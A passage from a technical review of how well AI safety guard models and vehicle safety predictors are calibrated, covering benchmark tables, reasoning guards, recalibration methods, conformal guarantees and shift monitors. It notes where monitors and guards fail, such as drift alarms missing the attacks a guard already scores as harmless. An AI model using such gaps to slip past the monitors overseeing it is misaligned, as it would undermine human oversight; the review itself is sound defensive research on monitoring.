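| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.085 | 0.33 | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.098 | 0.47 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.104 | 0.48 | 84.8 |
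| NemoGuard 8B | 0.1263 | 0.104 | 0.50 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.113 | 0.48 | 82.8 |

(The F1 column covers six of the datasets, because the seventh contains only harmless prompts.)

Newer guards weren't generally better calibrated. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024, had lower ECEs than Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, both from 2025. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but its probabilities were among the less reliable. Llama Guard 4's logarithmic score of 1.69 is more than twice the 0.69 a forecaster would get by always answering "50%". But its Brier score is much better than that forecaster's 0.25, so most of the logarithmic penalty probably comes from a limited number of texts where the model was nearly certain and wrong.

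LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, but it had the lowest average because its ECE never exceeded 16.0%, while every other guard exceeded 20% on at least one dataset. Its highest ECE was on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of only 7.1%, so a company whose traffic resembles that dataset might prefer Llama Guard 3.

Differences in how the two teams ran the guards or calculated ECE must explain a good part of the drop from 14.4% in 2024 to 8.75% in 2026, because the same guards had lower ECEs in the later study. On the OpenAI dataset, WildGuard's ECE was 33.8% in the study by Liu and colleagues and 20.6% in the one by Lek and colleagues. Llama Guard 3's was 13.9% in the earlier study and 7.1% in the later one.

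Hu's comparison, also from September 2026, used about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of several datasets. Aegis had an ECE of 0.076, WildGuard 0.092, Llama Guard 3 0.155 and ShieldGemma 0.178. WildGuard did much better than Llama Guard 3 here, but slightly worse in the comparison by Lek and colleagues.

Such a ranking can reverse when the share of harmful items in the test changes. In Hu's data, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless ones, while WildGuard missed 10.9% and wrongly flagged 13.1%. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, Llama Guard 3 would be wrong about 20% of the time and WildGuard about 12%. If only 1% of items were harmful, those error rates would be about 5% and 13%. Since the ECE of an overconfident guard roughly follows its error rate, Llama Guard 3 would probably look better calibrated on ordinary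 traffic, and WildGuard on a balanced test.

General-purpose models did worse than the guards. The six in Hu's study had an average ECE of 0.205, and all were overconfident. The worst was Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of harmless items. Its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. Its verdicts also depended on which letter was assigned to each answer. The question offered "flag" as option A and "do not flag" as option B, and swapping the letters cut the model's false-alarm rate from 97% to 33% on a dataset that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

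These six models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Logits aren't available for many newer models. For example, Hu could test GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts but couldn't calculate a logit score for it.

### Scoring the text under each label

Most guards read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard instead measures how well each label explains the text. It is built on LLaDA, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides, whereas most language models only predict the next word.

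To judge a reply, LLaDA-Guard works in four steps:

1. The software writes the label "unsafe" next to the conversation, as if it were already known.
2. It hides 15% of the reply's tokens and records the probability that the model gives to each hidden token. It does this for three random selections of tokens and combines the results into an estimate of how likely the whole reply is under that label.
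3. It does the same with the label "safe".
4. It subtracts one log-probability from the other and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with x for the reply and c for the prompt:

s = log p(x | c, unsafe) − log p(x | c, safe)

p(unsafe | x, c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the reply has an estimated log-probability of −40 under "unsafe" and −42 under "safe", then s = 2 and the risk score is 0.88. The last step has the same form as for an ordinary guard, but here the difference comes from many words of the reply rather than one verdict word. To judge a prompt, the software hides words in the prompt instead of the reply.

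Lek and colleagues argue that a guard trained to predict one word can rely on a few suspicious phrases and ignore the rest of the text. They tested this by revealing prompts to guards from left to right, 10% at a time. The scores of ordinary guards often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even when the context made it harmless. LLaDA-Guard's scores changed more gradually.

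The formula for the risk score assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on equal numbers of each. If only 1% of an operator's traffic is unsafe, a perfectly accurate s of 2 corresponds to a risk of about 7%, not the 88% the formula gives. An operator who knows the base rate can correct for this, but the published ECE doesn't measure how well the uncorrected scores would match the actual risk in real traffic.

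It is also unclear how much of LLaDA-Guard's better calibration comes from scoring the text. Lek and colleagues ran the same trained model as an ordinary guard by hiding the label and having the model fill it in. Its average F1 was about four points lower this way, but they didn't report its calibration. The test was somewhat unfair to the ordinary method because they had trained the model to score texts, not to predict labels. A separate model trained on the same data to predict labels would be a better comparison.

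Lek and colleagues also measured the overconfident error rate, the share of all cases in which the guard is wrong but more than 90% confident. If a guard judges 1,000 cases and makes 100 mistakes, 60 of them with more than 90% confidence, the rate is 6%. These errors are particularly harmful to an operator who sends uncertain cases to a person, because the guard doesn't mark them as uncertain. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher. A low rate alone proves little, since a guard that never exceeded 90% confidence would have a rate of zero however many mistakes it made.

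### What written reasoning does to the scores

Some recent guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The software can still calculate a score from the two verdict words, but that score now also depends on the reasoning. Chegini and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama-3-8B that they had trained on safety examples with written reasoning. Accuracy was higher with reasoning, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

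To see why, they stopped models partway through their reasoning and read the score after each token. In one example, the risk score for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99%. Across all the harmless messages that the models flagged, the average score rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Some rise was inevitable because the average includes only false alarms, but the scores could have stopped at 60% or 70% and instead came close to 100%.

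Reasoning can remove most false alarms and still make the remaining ones harder to filter out. Without reasoning, Llama-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts in one test. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, for a total of 453 false alarms. False alarms are hard to filter out when they get the same score as many unsafe texts, because no threshold can separate the two. Suppose that a guard gives a score of 0.999 to 50 of 1,000 safe texts and to 700 of 1,000 unsafe ones. At a threshold just below 0.999, it catches 70% of unsafe texts with a 5% false positive rate. To reduce that rate to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold above 0.999, and the guard then misses all 700 unsafe texts.

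The size of the effect depended on the model. Without safety training, Qwen2.5-32B caught 24.1% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 36.1% without reasoning, again at a 1% false positive rate. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 30.4% and 32.6%.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found even more extreme scores in GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that reads both text and images and writes about 238 tokens per verdict. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When false positives were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

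Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score without generating any text. It turns the conversation into a single list of numbers and compares that list with learned reference points for safe and harmful content. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%. It also judged replies slightly better than the reasoning guard, with an average F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, and took 68 milliseconds per verdict instead of about 10 seconds. The two guards are built on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

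ResponseGuard had a low ECE but still raised frequent false alarms when it checked replies as they were being written. Na ran it after every sentence and stopped the reply once the score passed 0.5. This stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. False alarms add up over the sentences of a reply, as they do over the steps of an agent.

In an earlier paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na tested whether reasoning improves accuracy by training the same small Llama model on the same examples in two ways, once to write reasoning before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed in only about 5% of cases, which suggests that the reasoning mostly justified a verdict the guard would have reached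 anyway.

This conflicts with the accuracy gains that Chegini and colleagues report, perhaps because the two studies removed the reasoning in different ways. Na trained a separate model to give direct verdicts, while Chegini and colleagues describe switching the reasoning off when the model is in use. A model that has learned to reason first may give worse verdicts if that reasoning is switched off.

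### When reasoning still helps

Reasoning is more useful when an operator can accept more false alarms. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, the gap between the modes with and without reasoning narrowed as the allowed false-positive rate rose from 1% to 3% and 5%. An operator might accept the higher rates if flagged messages go to a second check, but probably not if they are blocked outright.

Reasoning can also help at strict thresholds if the model already raises few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues tested whether models could detect answers that the supplied documents didn't support. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at its default threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. This task requires comparing an answer with a source, which takes more reasoning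 than judging whether a short message is abusive.

On prompts, GuardReasoner-VL had a higher average F1 than ResponseGuard (78.7 against 75.9). Most of the difference came from images, and on text alone the two were within about a point. Na reports that the clearest advantages on text were for prompts with ambiguous intent. Na also expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that combine several conditions, and cases where the guard has to look something up, but tested none of these.

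Operators can also combine scores produced with and without reasoning. In the tests on unsupported answers, Chegini and colleagues averaged QwQ-32B's two scores. On the Covid-19 questions, the average caught 79.2% of bad answers at a 1% false positive rate, more than either score did alone. The safety results were mixed. Averaging raised Qwen2.5-14B's detection rate slightly, to 33.9%, but Qwen2.5-32B still did best without reasoning. Running both modes also takes at least as much computation as reasoning about every message.

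Another option is to instruct the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. With reasoning turned on, this raised QwQ-32B's detection rate on one dataset of real user messages from 21.5% to 40.1%, again at 1% false positives. Overall, direct verdicts still did better at that false-positive rate.

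## How can an assessor's calibration be improved?

Developers can often correct a guard's scores without retraining it, by passing each score through a simple formula. The data required ranges from a blank message to thousands of labelled cases. Temperature scaling, one of the simplest methods, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of three guards by roughly 20–30% when researchers fitted it to 100 labelled cases that resembled the test data. All of these methods can fail when the guard starts receiving different kinds of inputs.

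### Corrections that need no labels

Many guards favour one verdict even when there is nothing to judge. Contextual calibration is meant to correct this bias. The developer runs the guard on a message with no content, such as a space or "N/A", and records the probability of each verdict. For every real message, the software then divides each verdict's probability by that verdict's probability on the empty message, and rescales the two results to add up to 1.

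Llama Guard gives a blank message a probability of 0.755 for "safe" and 0.245 for "unsafe". If it gives a real message 0.5 for each, dividing by the blank-message probabilities gives 0.5 / 0.245 = 2.04 for "unsafe" and 0.5 / 0.755 = 0.66 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a corrected risk score of about 0.76.

Contextual calibration assumes that a blank message should score 0.5. This is questionable, because a blank message is harmless and a good guard should label it safe. WildGuard does so with a probability of 99.5%. Contextual calibration treats this correct verdict as a bias, and correcting for it would raise a WildGuard risk score of 0.01 to about 0.67.

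Batch calibration replaces the guard's verdict on the blank message with its average verdict on a batch of real, unlabelled messages. This assumes that the guard should favour neither verdict on average, which is wrong if nearly all the messages are safe or nearly all are unsafe. On a test set of 100 unsafe prompts, Liu and colleagues found that batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%.

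### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern classifiers of images and documents were badly calibrated. The most effective remedy was often to divide the logits by a single number T, called the temperature. For a guard with two verdicts, the corrected risk score is

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Here z is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which become about 10 to 1, or a score of 0.91. Similarly, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.01 becomes 0.09.

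Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest logarithmic score on labelled cases the guard didn't see in training. If a guard gives 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.99 and only 91 are correct, the best T is about 2, because it turns 0.99 into 0.91.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it can't improve the AUROC or the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. An operator who used to block every message scoring above 0.99 would have to lower the threshold to 0.91 to block the same messages. But the operator can then read the score as a probability.

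Hu fitted a temperature to each of six general-purpose models acting as moderators. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B, which was right only 54% of the time, had the highest temperature, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. Its corrected scores are better calibrated because they are closer to its actual accuracy, but the model is no better at moderation.

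Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on two halves of the same pool, in which about half the items were harmful. The results therefore show how well temperature scaling can work when the labelled cases match the traffic, but provide little evidence of how well it works otherwise.

A single temperature also can't fix a guard that overstates the risk of everything, because any temperature that lowers the high scores raises the low ones. Platt scaling fixes this by replacing z/T with az + b, where b shifts all the log odds up or down by the same amount. Developers fit a and b to labelled cases.

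### Tests on nine guards

Liu and colleagues tried contextual calibration, batch calibration and temperature scaling on the nine guards whose calibration they had measured. Most of their datasets had no separate labelled data, so they fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a small set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound unsafe, and used that temperature for every dataset. The table shows some of the average ECEs.

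| Guard | What it judged | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5% | 25.8% | 29.1% | 26.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 22.9% | 20.0% | 24.1% | 22.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% | 16.1% |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4% | 24.1% | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies | 24.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% | 22.0% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Replies | 17.8% | 26.5% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
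| MD-Judge | Replies | 11.4% | 33.3% | 14.6% | 14.5% |

On prompts, contextual calibration gave the lowest average calibration error for four of the six guards. On replies, temperature scaling lowered the error of eight of the nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The exception was MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident to begin with. Contextual calibration made seven of the nine worse on replies, and Liu and colleagues suggest that an empty message is a poor guide to a guard's bias when the real input is a long exchange.

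The result for prompts is weaker than it appears because two of the seven prompt datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so any method that raises risk scores will do well on them. After contextual calibration, WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on these two datasets, but it rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe. Without the two all-unsafe datasets, contextual calibration lowers average ECE for only two of the six guards.

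The same problem affects the test on jailbreak prompts. Contextual calibration cut the average ECE of the six guards from about 51% to 44%, compared with 49% for temperature scaling. But these prompts came from attacks, so higher risk scores were likely to be more accurate whether or not the method had found a real bias.

Temperature scaling worked much better with suitable data. Liu and colleagues took 100 cases from the training set of WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and replies, and refitted the temperatures of three guards. They then tested the guards on WildGuardMix's separate test set:

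| Guard | What it judged | Uncorrected | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on 100 similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard | Replies | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Replies | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

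A company that can label 100 of its own cases should probably do that before trying contextual calibration. Even then, the errors on prompts stayed well above 10%, the level that Liu and colleagues regard as poor.

### Isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides the log odds of every score by the same number. If a guard's scores are accurate below 0.5 and far too high above it, no single temperature will correct the high scores and leave the low ones accurate. Isotonic regression can correct almost any pattern of errors, as long as the actual risk never falls as the score rises.

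Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. The software sorts the labelled cases by score and finds the steps with the smallest squared error. Suppose four cases have scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and only those at 0.6 and 0.9 are unsafe. The case at 0.7 is safe although the one at 0.6 is unsafe, so the software merges the two and gives both the average of their labels, 0.5 (counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0). The corrected values are then 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out that the data determine the edges of the steps, whereas in ordinary binning the developer fixes them in advance.

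The example also shows why the method needs more data than temperature scaling. The method has assigned a risk of exactly 0 to low scores and exactly 1 to high ones, based on a single case each. Low risks are especially hard to learn. If the true risk on a step is 1% and the step contains 100 labelled cases, there is a 37% chance that none of them is unsafe, which would make the corrected score zero.

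Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it gives the same score to all cases on the same step of its fitted curve. It therefore can't make the guard better at telling safe from unsafe cases, and it may remove distinctions that the original scores contained.

### When the base rate changes

Guard models often learn from data in which about half the cases are unsafe, while in real traffic the share may be 1% or less. *Shift Happens* calls this a prior probability shift, in which the base rate changes but safe and unsafe cases each look the same as before. Under such a shift, developers can correct the scores exactly using only the old and new base rates.

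The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. Let L be the number of times more common a given score is among unsafe cases than among safe ones. If the guard is calibrated at a base rate of π₀, a score of p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = L × π₀ / (1 − π₀)

At a new base rate π₁, L stays the same and only the last factor changes. The corrected score p′ therefore satisfies

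p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

For a guard calibrated on data where half the cases are unsafe, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a case is unsafe. If only 1% of real cases are unsafe, the formula multiplies these odds by 1/99, which gives 0.091, or a probability of about 0.08. The score drops this far because unsafe cases are rare, which is also why most flags can be wrong.

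*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a perfect classifier needs this correction, because its probabilities were right only for the old base rate. But the formula also carries over any errors in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds keeps its size after the correction, although the error in the probability may grow or shrink. For example, if an overconfident guard gives 0.99 where the right score is 0.90, correcting for a base rate of 1% changes these scores to 0.50 and 0.08, so the error grows from 9 percentage points to 42. Developers should therefore fix overconfidence first, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also advises for classifiers in general.

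The assumption that examples in each class look the same as before often fails for safety data. Test sets tend to include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while most real requests are not borderline. A high score may then be stronger evidence of harm in real traffic than in the test, which would make the corrected score too low. If attackers have learned to write prompts that look harmless, low scores will understate the risk.

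### Calibration during training

Developers can also change how they train the guard. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard, UniGuard-0.6B, to give more reliable scores on unfamiliar kinds of input. They started with the smallest Qwen3Guard model and had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 public safety cases in several forms, such as a conversation or a log of an agent's actions. This produced about 8,500 training examples.

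One part of the training penalty compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case, c, with r, the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case:

λ_over · max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + λ_under · max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

The penalty applies only to the part of the gap between c and r that exceeds 0.05. Pham and colleagues set λ_over to 0.2 and λ_under to 0.1, so the penalty for overconfidence is twice that for equally large underconfidence. If c is 0.95 and r is 0.70, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.008. Swapping the two values gives 0.004. They penalize overconfidence more because the system may act on a confident mistake, whereas a person can review an uncertain case.

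The target r comes from the guard's own probabilities, not from an observed frequency. If the guard memorises every version of a case and gives each correct label a probability near 1, both c and r will be near 1 and the penalty will vanish. The method therefore depends on some versions being harder for the guard than others.

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks containing kinds of agent logs or written policies that it hadn't seen in training. Its average ECE was 7.94%, compared with about 30% without the calibration penalty. Other remedies had higher averages on the same benchmarks: 18.46% for temperature scaling, 15.34% for contextual calibration and 10.25% for Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict the right temperature. Accuracy hardly changed. On ordinary prompts and replies, which the original Qwen3Guard model already handled well, the average ECE stayed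 at about 6.5%.

They also tested a system that accepts the guard's verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes other cases to a person or a stronger model. They chose the threshold on held-out cases similar to the training data, requiring the guard to handle at least 80% of them. Then they applied it to the three new benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Handled automatically, with penalty | F1 on those | Handled automatically, without penalty | F1 on those |
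|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73.3% | 75.0 | 34.1% | 87.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78.4% | 67.2 | 41.9% | 79.9 |
| DynaBench | 75.9% | 82.3 | 40.7% | 85.4 |

With the penalty, the share of cases handled automatically stayed close to the planned 80%, so an operator could predict the reviewers' workload much better. The guard without the penalty gave more accurate verdicts, but at least partly because it handled only the easiest cases automatically. Pham and colleagues don't report its accuracy with the threshold lowered until both guards handle the same share of cases, which would be a fair comparison.

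Calibration can also improve as a side effect of other training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards for semantic robustness, so that their scores would depend more on a text's meaning than on its wording. It reports that the resulting guards were calibrated at least as well as temperature-scaled ones.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee, without changing the scores. Suppose an operator wants to catch at least 90% of attacks and has 60 labelled attacks that weren't used to train the guard. The operator multiplies 61 by 0.9 to get 54.9, rounds up to 55, and sets the threshold at the 55th-highest risk score among the 60 examples.

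This works because, if the next attack comes from the same source as the 60 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 61 possible positions among them. It reaches the threshold in 55 of those positions, so the guard catches it with a probability of at least 55/61, or just over 90%. The scores don't have to be calibrated or even informative, but the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probabilities.

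Nine example attacks can support a 90% guarantee, but a 99% guarantee requires 99 attacks. With too few, the method sets the threshold so low that the guard flags everything.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the idea to attacks that unfold over several messages. Its calibration data consists of malicious conversations, each labelled with the point at which the chatbot first gives a harmful reply. The software scores the conversation after every turn and stops it when the score crosses the threshold. This guarantees a chosen probability, such as 90%, of stopping a malicious conversation before the user sees a harmful reply.

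The guarantee held across all 78 tested combinations of dataset, setting and guard, apart from small dips that chance could explain. In one of these settings, it also held with calibration sets of 60, 45, 30 and 15 conversations instead of 416.

However, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new attacks. An operator has only one calibration set, and with 60 examples the true detection rate could reasonably be from about 82% to 96%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of attack separately, so a guard could catch every common attack but miss every example of a rare one.

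The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. Zhang and colleagues note that software could meet it by stopping every conversation at the start, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the scores separate attacks from harmless conversations. In one test, they used human-written attacks against a chatbot instructed to be unusually compliant. With 5% of harmless conversations stopped, 47.2% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 56.2% for the best existing guard. Guaranteeing that 90% of these attacks fail would therefore mean stopping far more than 5% of harmless conversations.

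The guarantee still holds if attacks become more or less common, because the calibration set contains only attacks, but it may not hold if the attacks themselves change. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the detection rate stayed above the promised level in most cases but not all. They suggest that a company could make its data exchangeable by hiring testers at random from a pool. That would justify a guarantee about other testers from the pool, but not about real attackers, who come from outside it.

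### Repairing a guarantee after a shift

In theory, an operator can restore a conformal guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new traffic. Setting the weights requires estimating how much more common each kind of case has become. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an approximate version of this method on four guards. The software returned a set of possible labels that was meant to include the true one 90% of the time.

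Before the shift, the prediction sets included the true label in 88–92% of cases. On paraphrased harmful prompts, that rate fell to 17.5% for Llama Guard and 39.5% for a guard based on DeBERTa. These drops are much larger than ordinary drift would cause, because Leong calibrated only on harmless prompts and tested only on harmful ones.

Reweighting raised the DeBERTa guard's figure to 78.5% but barely changed the figures for the other three guards. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using the guard's internal activity. For those three guards, the classifier separated old and new prompts perfectly, so every old prompt got the same minimum weight and the correction had no effect. The software gave no warning of this. On a set of public jailbreaks, compressing the internal activity to 32 numbers per prompt largely solved the problem for Llama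 Guard, whose figure rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma, whose figure rose from 69.0% to 89.5%.

### How often to recalibrate

None of these studies supports recalibrating on a fixed schedule, such as once a month. It makes more sense to recalibrate when something relevant changes, but noticing the change is hard.

Changes among ordinary users often show up in the guard's scores. Leong's monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm if their distributions differ too much. It correctly detected 86.8% of 800 simulated shifts, after about 40 prompts on average with the 100-score window. The shifts were abrupt changes from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so gradual ones would probably take longer to detect. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on a realistic mix of harmless traffic, until Leong reset the alarm threshold using similar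 traffic.

A monitor of this kind can miss the attacks that matter most, which are the ones the guard also misses. Leong collected 22 attacks to which the DeBERTa guard had wrongly given low risk scores. Because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts, the monitor failed to detect the attacks in 38 of 40 runs.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for new attack methods in the chatbot's internal activity. For each known method, its detector, Persist-3, measures how unusual the last ten attack prompts would be if they came from that method. It raises an alarm only if every known method fits badly three times in a row. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of new methods, and an alternative that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either one to an existing guard increased the share of originally successful attacks that were flagged by 7 to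 10 percentage points. But both detectors assume a stream of only attacks, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

Since alarms miss so many changes, operators also need to label a random sample of recent cases from time to time, including some with low scores. If only 1% of requests are unsafe, a random sample of 100 will contain about one unsafe case, which is too few to fit a temperature. Operators can spend less on labeling by fitting the temperature on a sample with extra unsafe cases, then correcting for the base rate, which they estimate from a larger random sample.

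Changes to the subject system are easier to plan for, because the company usually knows when it is about to release a new version. It can run a saved set of prompts through the new chatbot, label the replies and refit the correction before release. Even a guard that only reads text needs this, because its calibration can vary from chatbot to chatbot.

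## How is the safety of an unfolding situation predicted?

Unlike a guard model that judges a finished reply, an assessor watching a moving car has to forecast what will happen next, because a car that is on the track now may be off it three seconds later. Most tests of such forecasts use simulated robots or small cars. In the main study, recalibration brought the average calibration error for a simulated racing car below 0.01, even 180 steps ahead. However, the same type of predictor classified more than half of the unsafe cases as safe when forecasting that far ahead.

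Forecasting is harder than judging a text partly because small errors build up over the steps before the outcome. The system also keeps acting during those steps, so its decisions affect whether it stays safe. The assessor usually sees only part of the state. For example, one camera image shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving.

An assessor that looks only at the next moment can miss dangers that are already hard to avoid. In a driving task in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), 18.8% of runs failed with a guardrail trained on long-term consequences, compared with 55.6% with a short-sighted one.

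### Predicting safety from camera images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predicted the safety of three systems that neural networks steer using camera images:

- The cart pole is a simulated cart that balances a pole, which is safe while it leans no more than 6 degrees.
- The racing car is also simulated, and is safe while it is on the track.
- The donkey car is a small physical car on a two-lane track, and is safe while it stays in the right-hand lane.

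The predictor receives the last m images, along with the steering commands, but no equations for how the car moves. It estimates

P( φ(x_{i+k}) = 1 | y_{i−m+1}, …, y_i )

Here y_i is the image at step i, x_{i+k} is the system's true state k steps later, and φ (phi) is 1 if that state is safe. k is called the horizon. Even if the state fully determines how the car will move, the answer is a probability, because different states can produce the same images.

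The formula concerns only the state at step k, so a car that leaves the track at step 50 and is back on it at step 60 counts as safe for k = 60. An operator who needs the car to stay on the track throughout would have to label the training cases differently.

To get those cases, the researchers let each controller drive and labelled each series of images by whether the system was safe k steps later. They used 240,000 training examples for the racing car. For the donkey car, people had to label more than 10,000 images, which took roughly 5 to 10 hours.

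Mao and colleagues compared monolithic predictors, which predict safety directly from images, with composite predictors, which first forecast what will happen and then assess whether it is safe. In most of the composite versions, one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a second predicts the lists for later steps, and a third classifies the predicted state as safe or unsafe.

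### A safety label or a safety chance?

Either design can give a safety label ("safe" or "unsafe") or a safety chance (the probability of staying safe). If a car in a certain position stays safe 60% of the time, the best label is "safe", which will be wrong in 40% of cases, while a safety chance of 0.6 is exactly right.

The table shows results for a monolithic predictor that uses a standard image-recognition network. F1 here measures how well it identifies safe cases. (Mao and colleagues call an unsafe case labelled safe a "false positive", the reverse of the usage for guard models.)

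| System | Steps ahead | F1 of labels | Unsafe cases called safe | ECE before correction | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 | 27% | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Racing car | 120 | 79.5 | 39% | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| Racing car | 180 | 73.8 | 54% | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Cart pole | 10 | 99.7 | 8% | 0.135 | 0.003 |
| Cart pole | 20 | 94.5 | 28% | 0.403 | 0.003 |
| Cart pole | 30 | 95.2 | 34% | 0.739 | 0.006 |
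| Donkey car | 30 | 89.0 | 26% | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Donkey car | 60 | 83.7 | 37% | 0.181 | 0.061 |
| Donkey car | 90 | 77.2 | 43% | 0.280 | 0.075 |

Both the labels and the uncorrected probabilities got worse at longer horizons. To correct the probabilities, Mao and colleagues tried seven methods on separate data and kept the one with the lowest calibration error. Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car, and a variant of it for the other two systems. After correction, the racing car's calibration error was about the same at 180 steps as at 60.

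The predicted probabilities were harder to correct for the donkey car. At 90 steps, the calibration error remaining after correction ranged from 0.03 to 0.24 across the eight predictors tested, so good calibration in a simulator doesn't guarantee good calibration on a physical car.

Mao and colleagues trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, which gives scores suited to a base rate of 50% and may explain some of the uncorrected error. The uncorrected cart-pole figures are also doubtful. The study reports an ECE of 0.739 and a Brier score of 0.190, but a Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE for the same predictions, which is about 0.546 here.

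Mao and colleagues conclude that for very uncertain systems, predicting the chance of safety makes more sense than predicting a label. That seems right, but a low calibration error is also easier to achieve, since even a constant forecast can have one. The corrected racing-car forecasts had a Brier score of 0.127 at 180 steps, but how good that is depends on how often the car was safe.

### Does it help to forecast the future first?

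Mao and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that composite predictors do better at long horizons because each part has a simpler job. They built monolithic and composite versions with each of three kinds of sequence network. At the longest horizon, the composite version had the higher F1 with all three networks for the cart pole and the donkey car, but the lower F1 with all three for the racing car. The best racing-car predictor was composite, with an F1 of 79.0 at 180 steps, but it compressed the images differently and had no monolithic counterpart.

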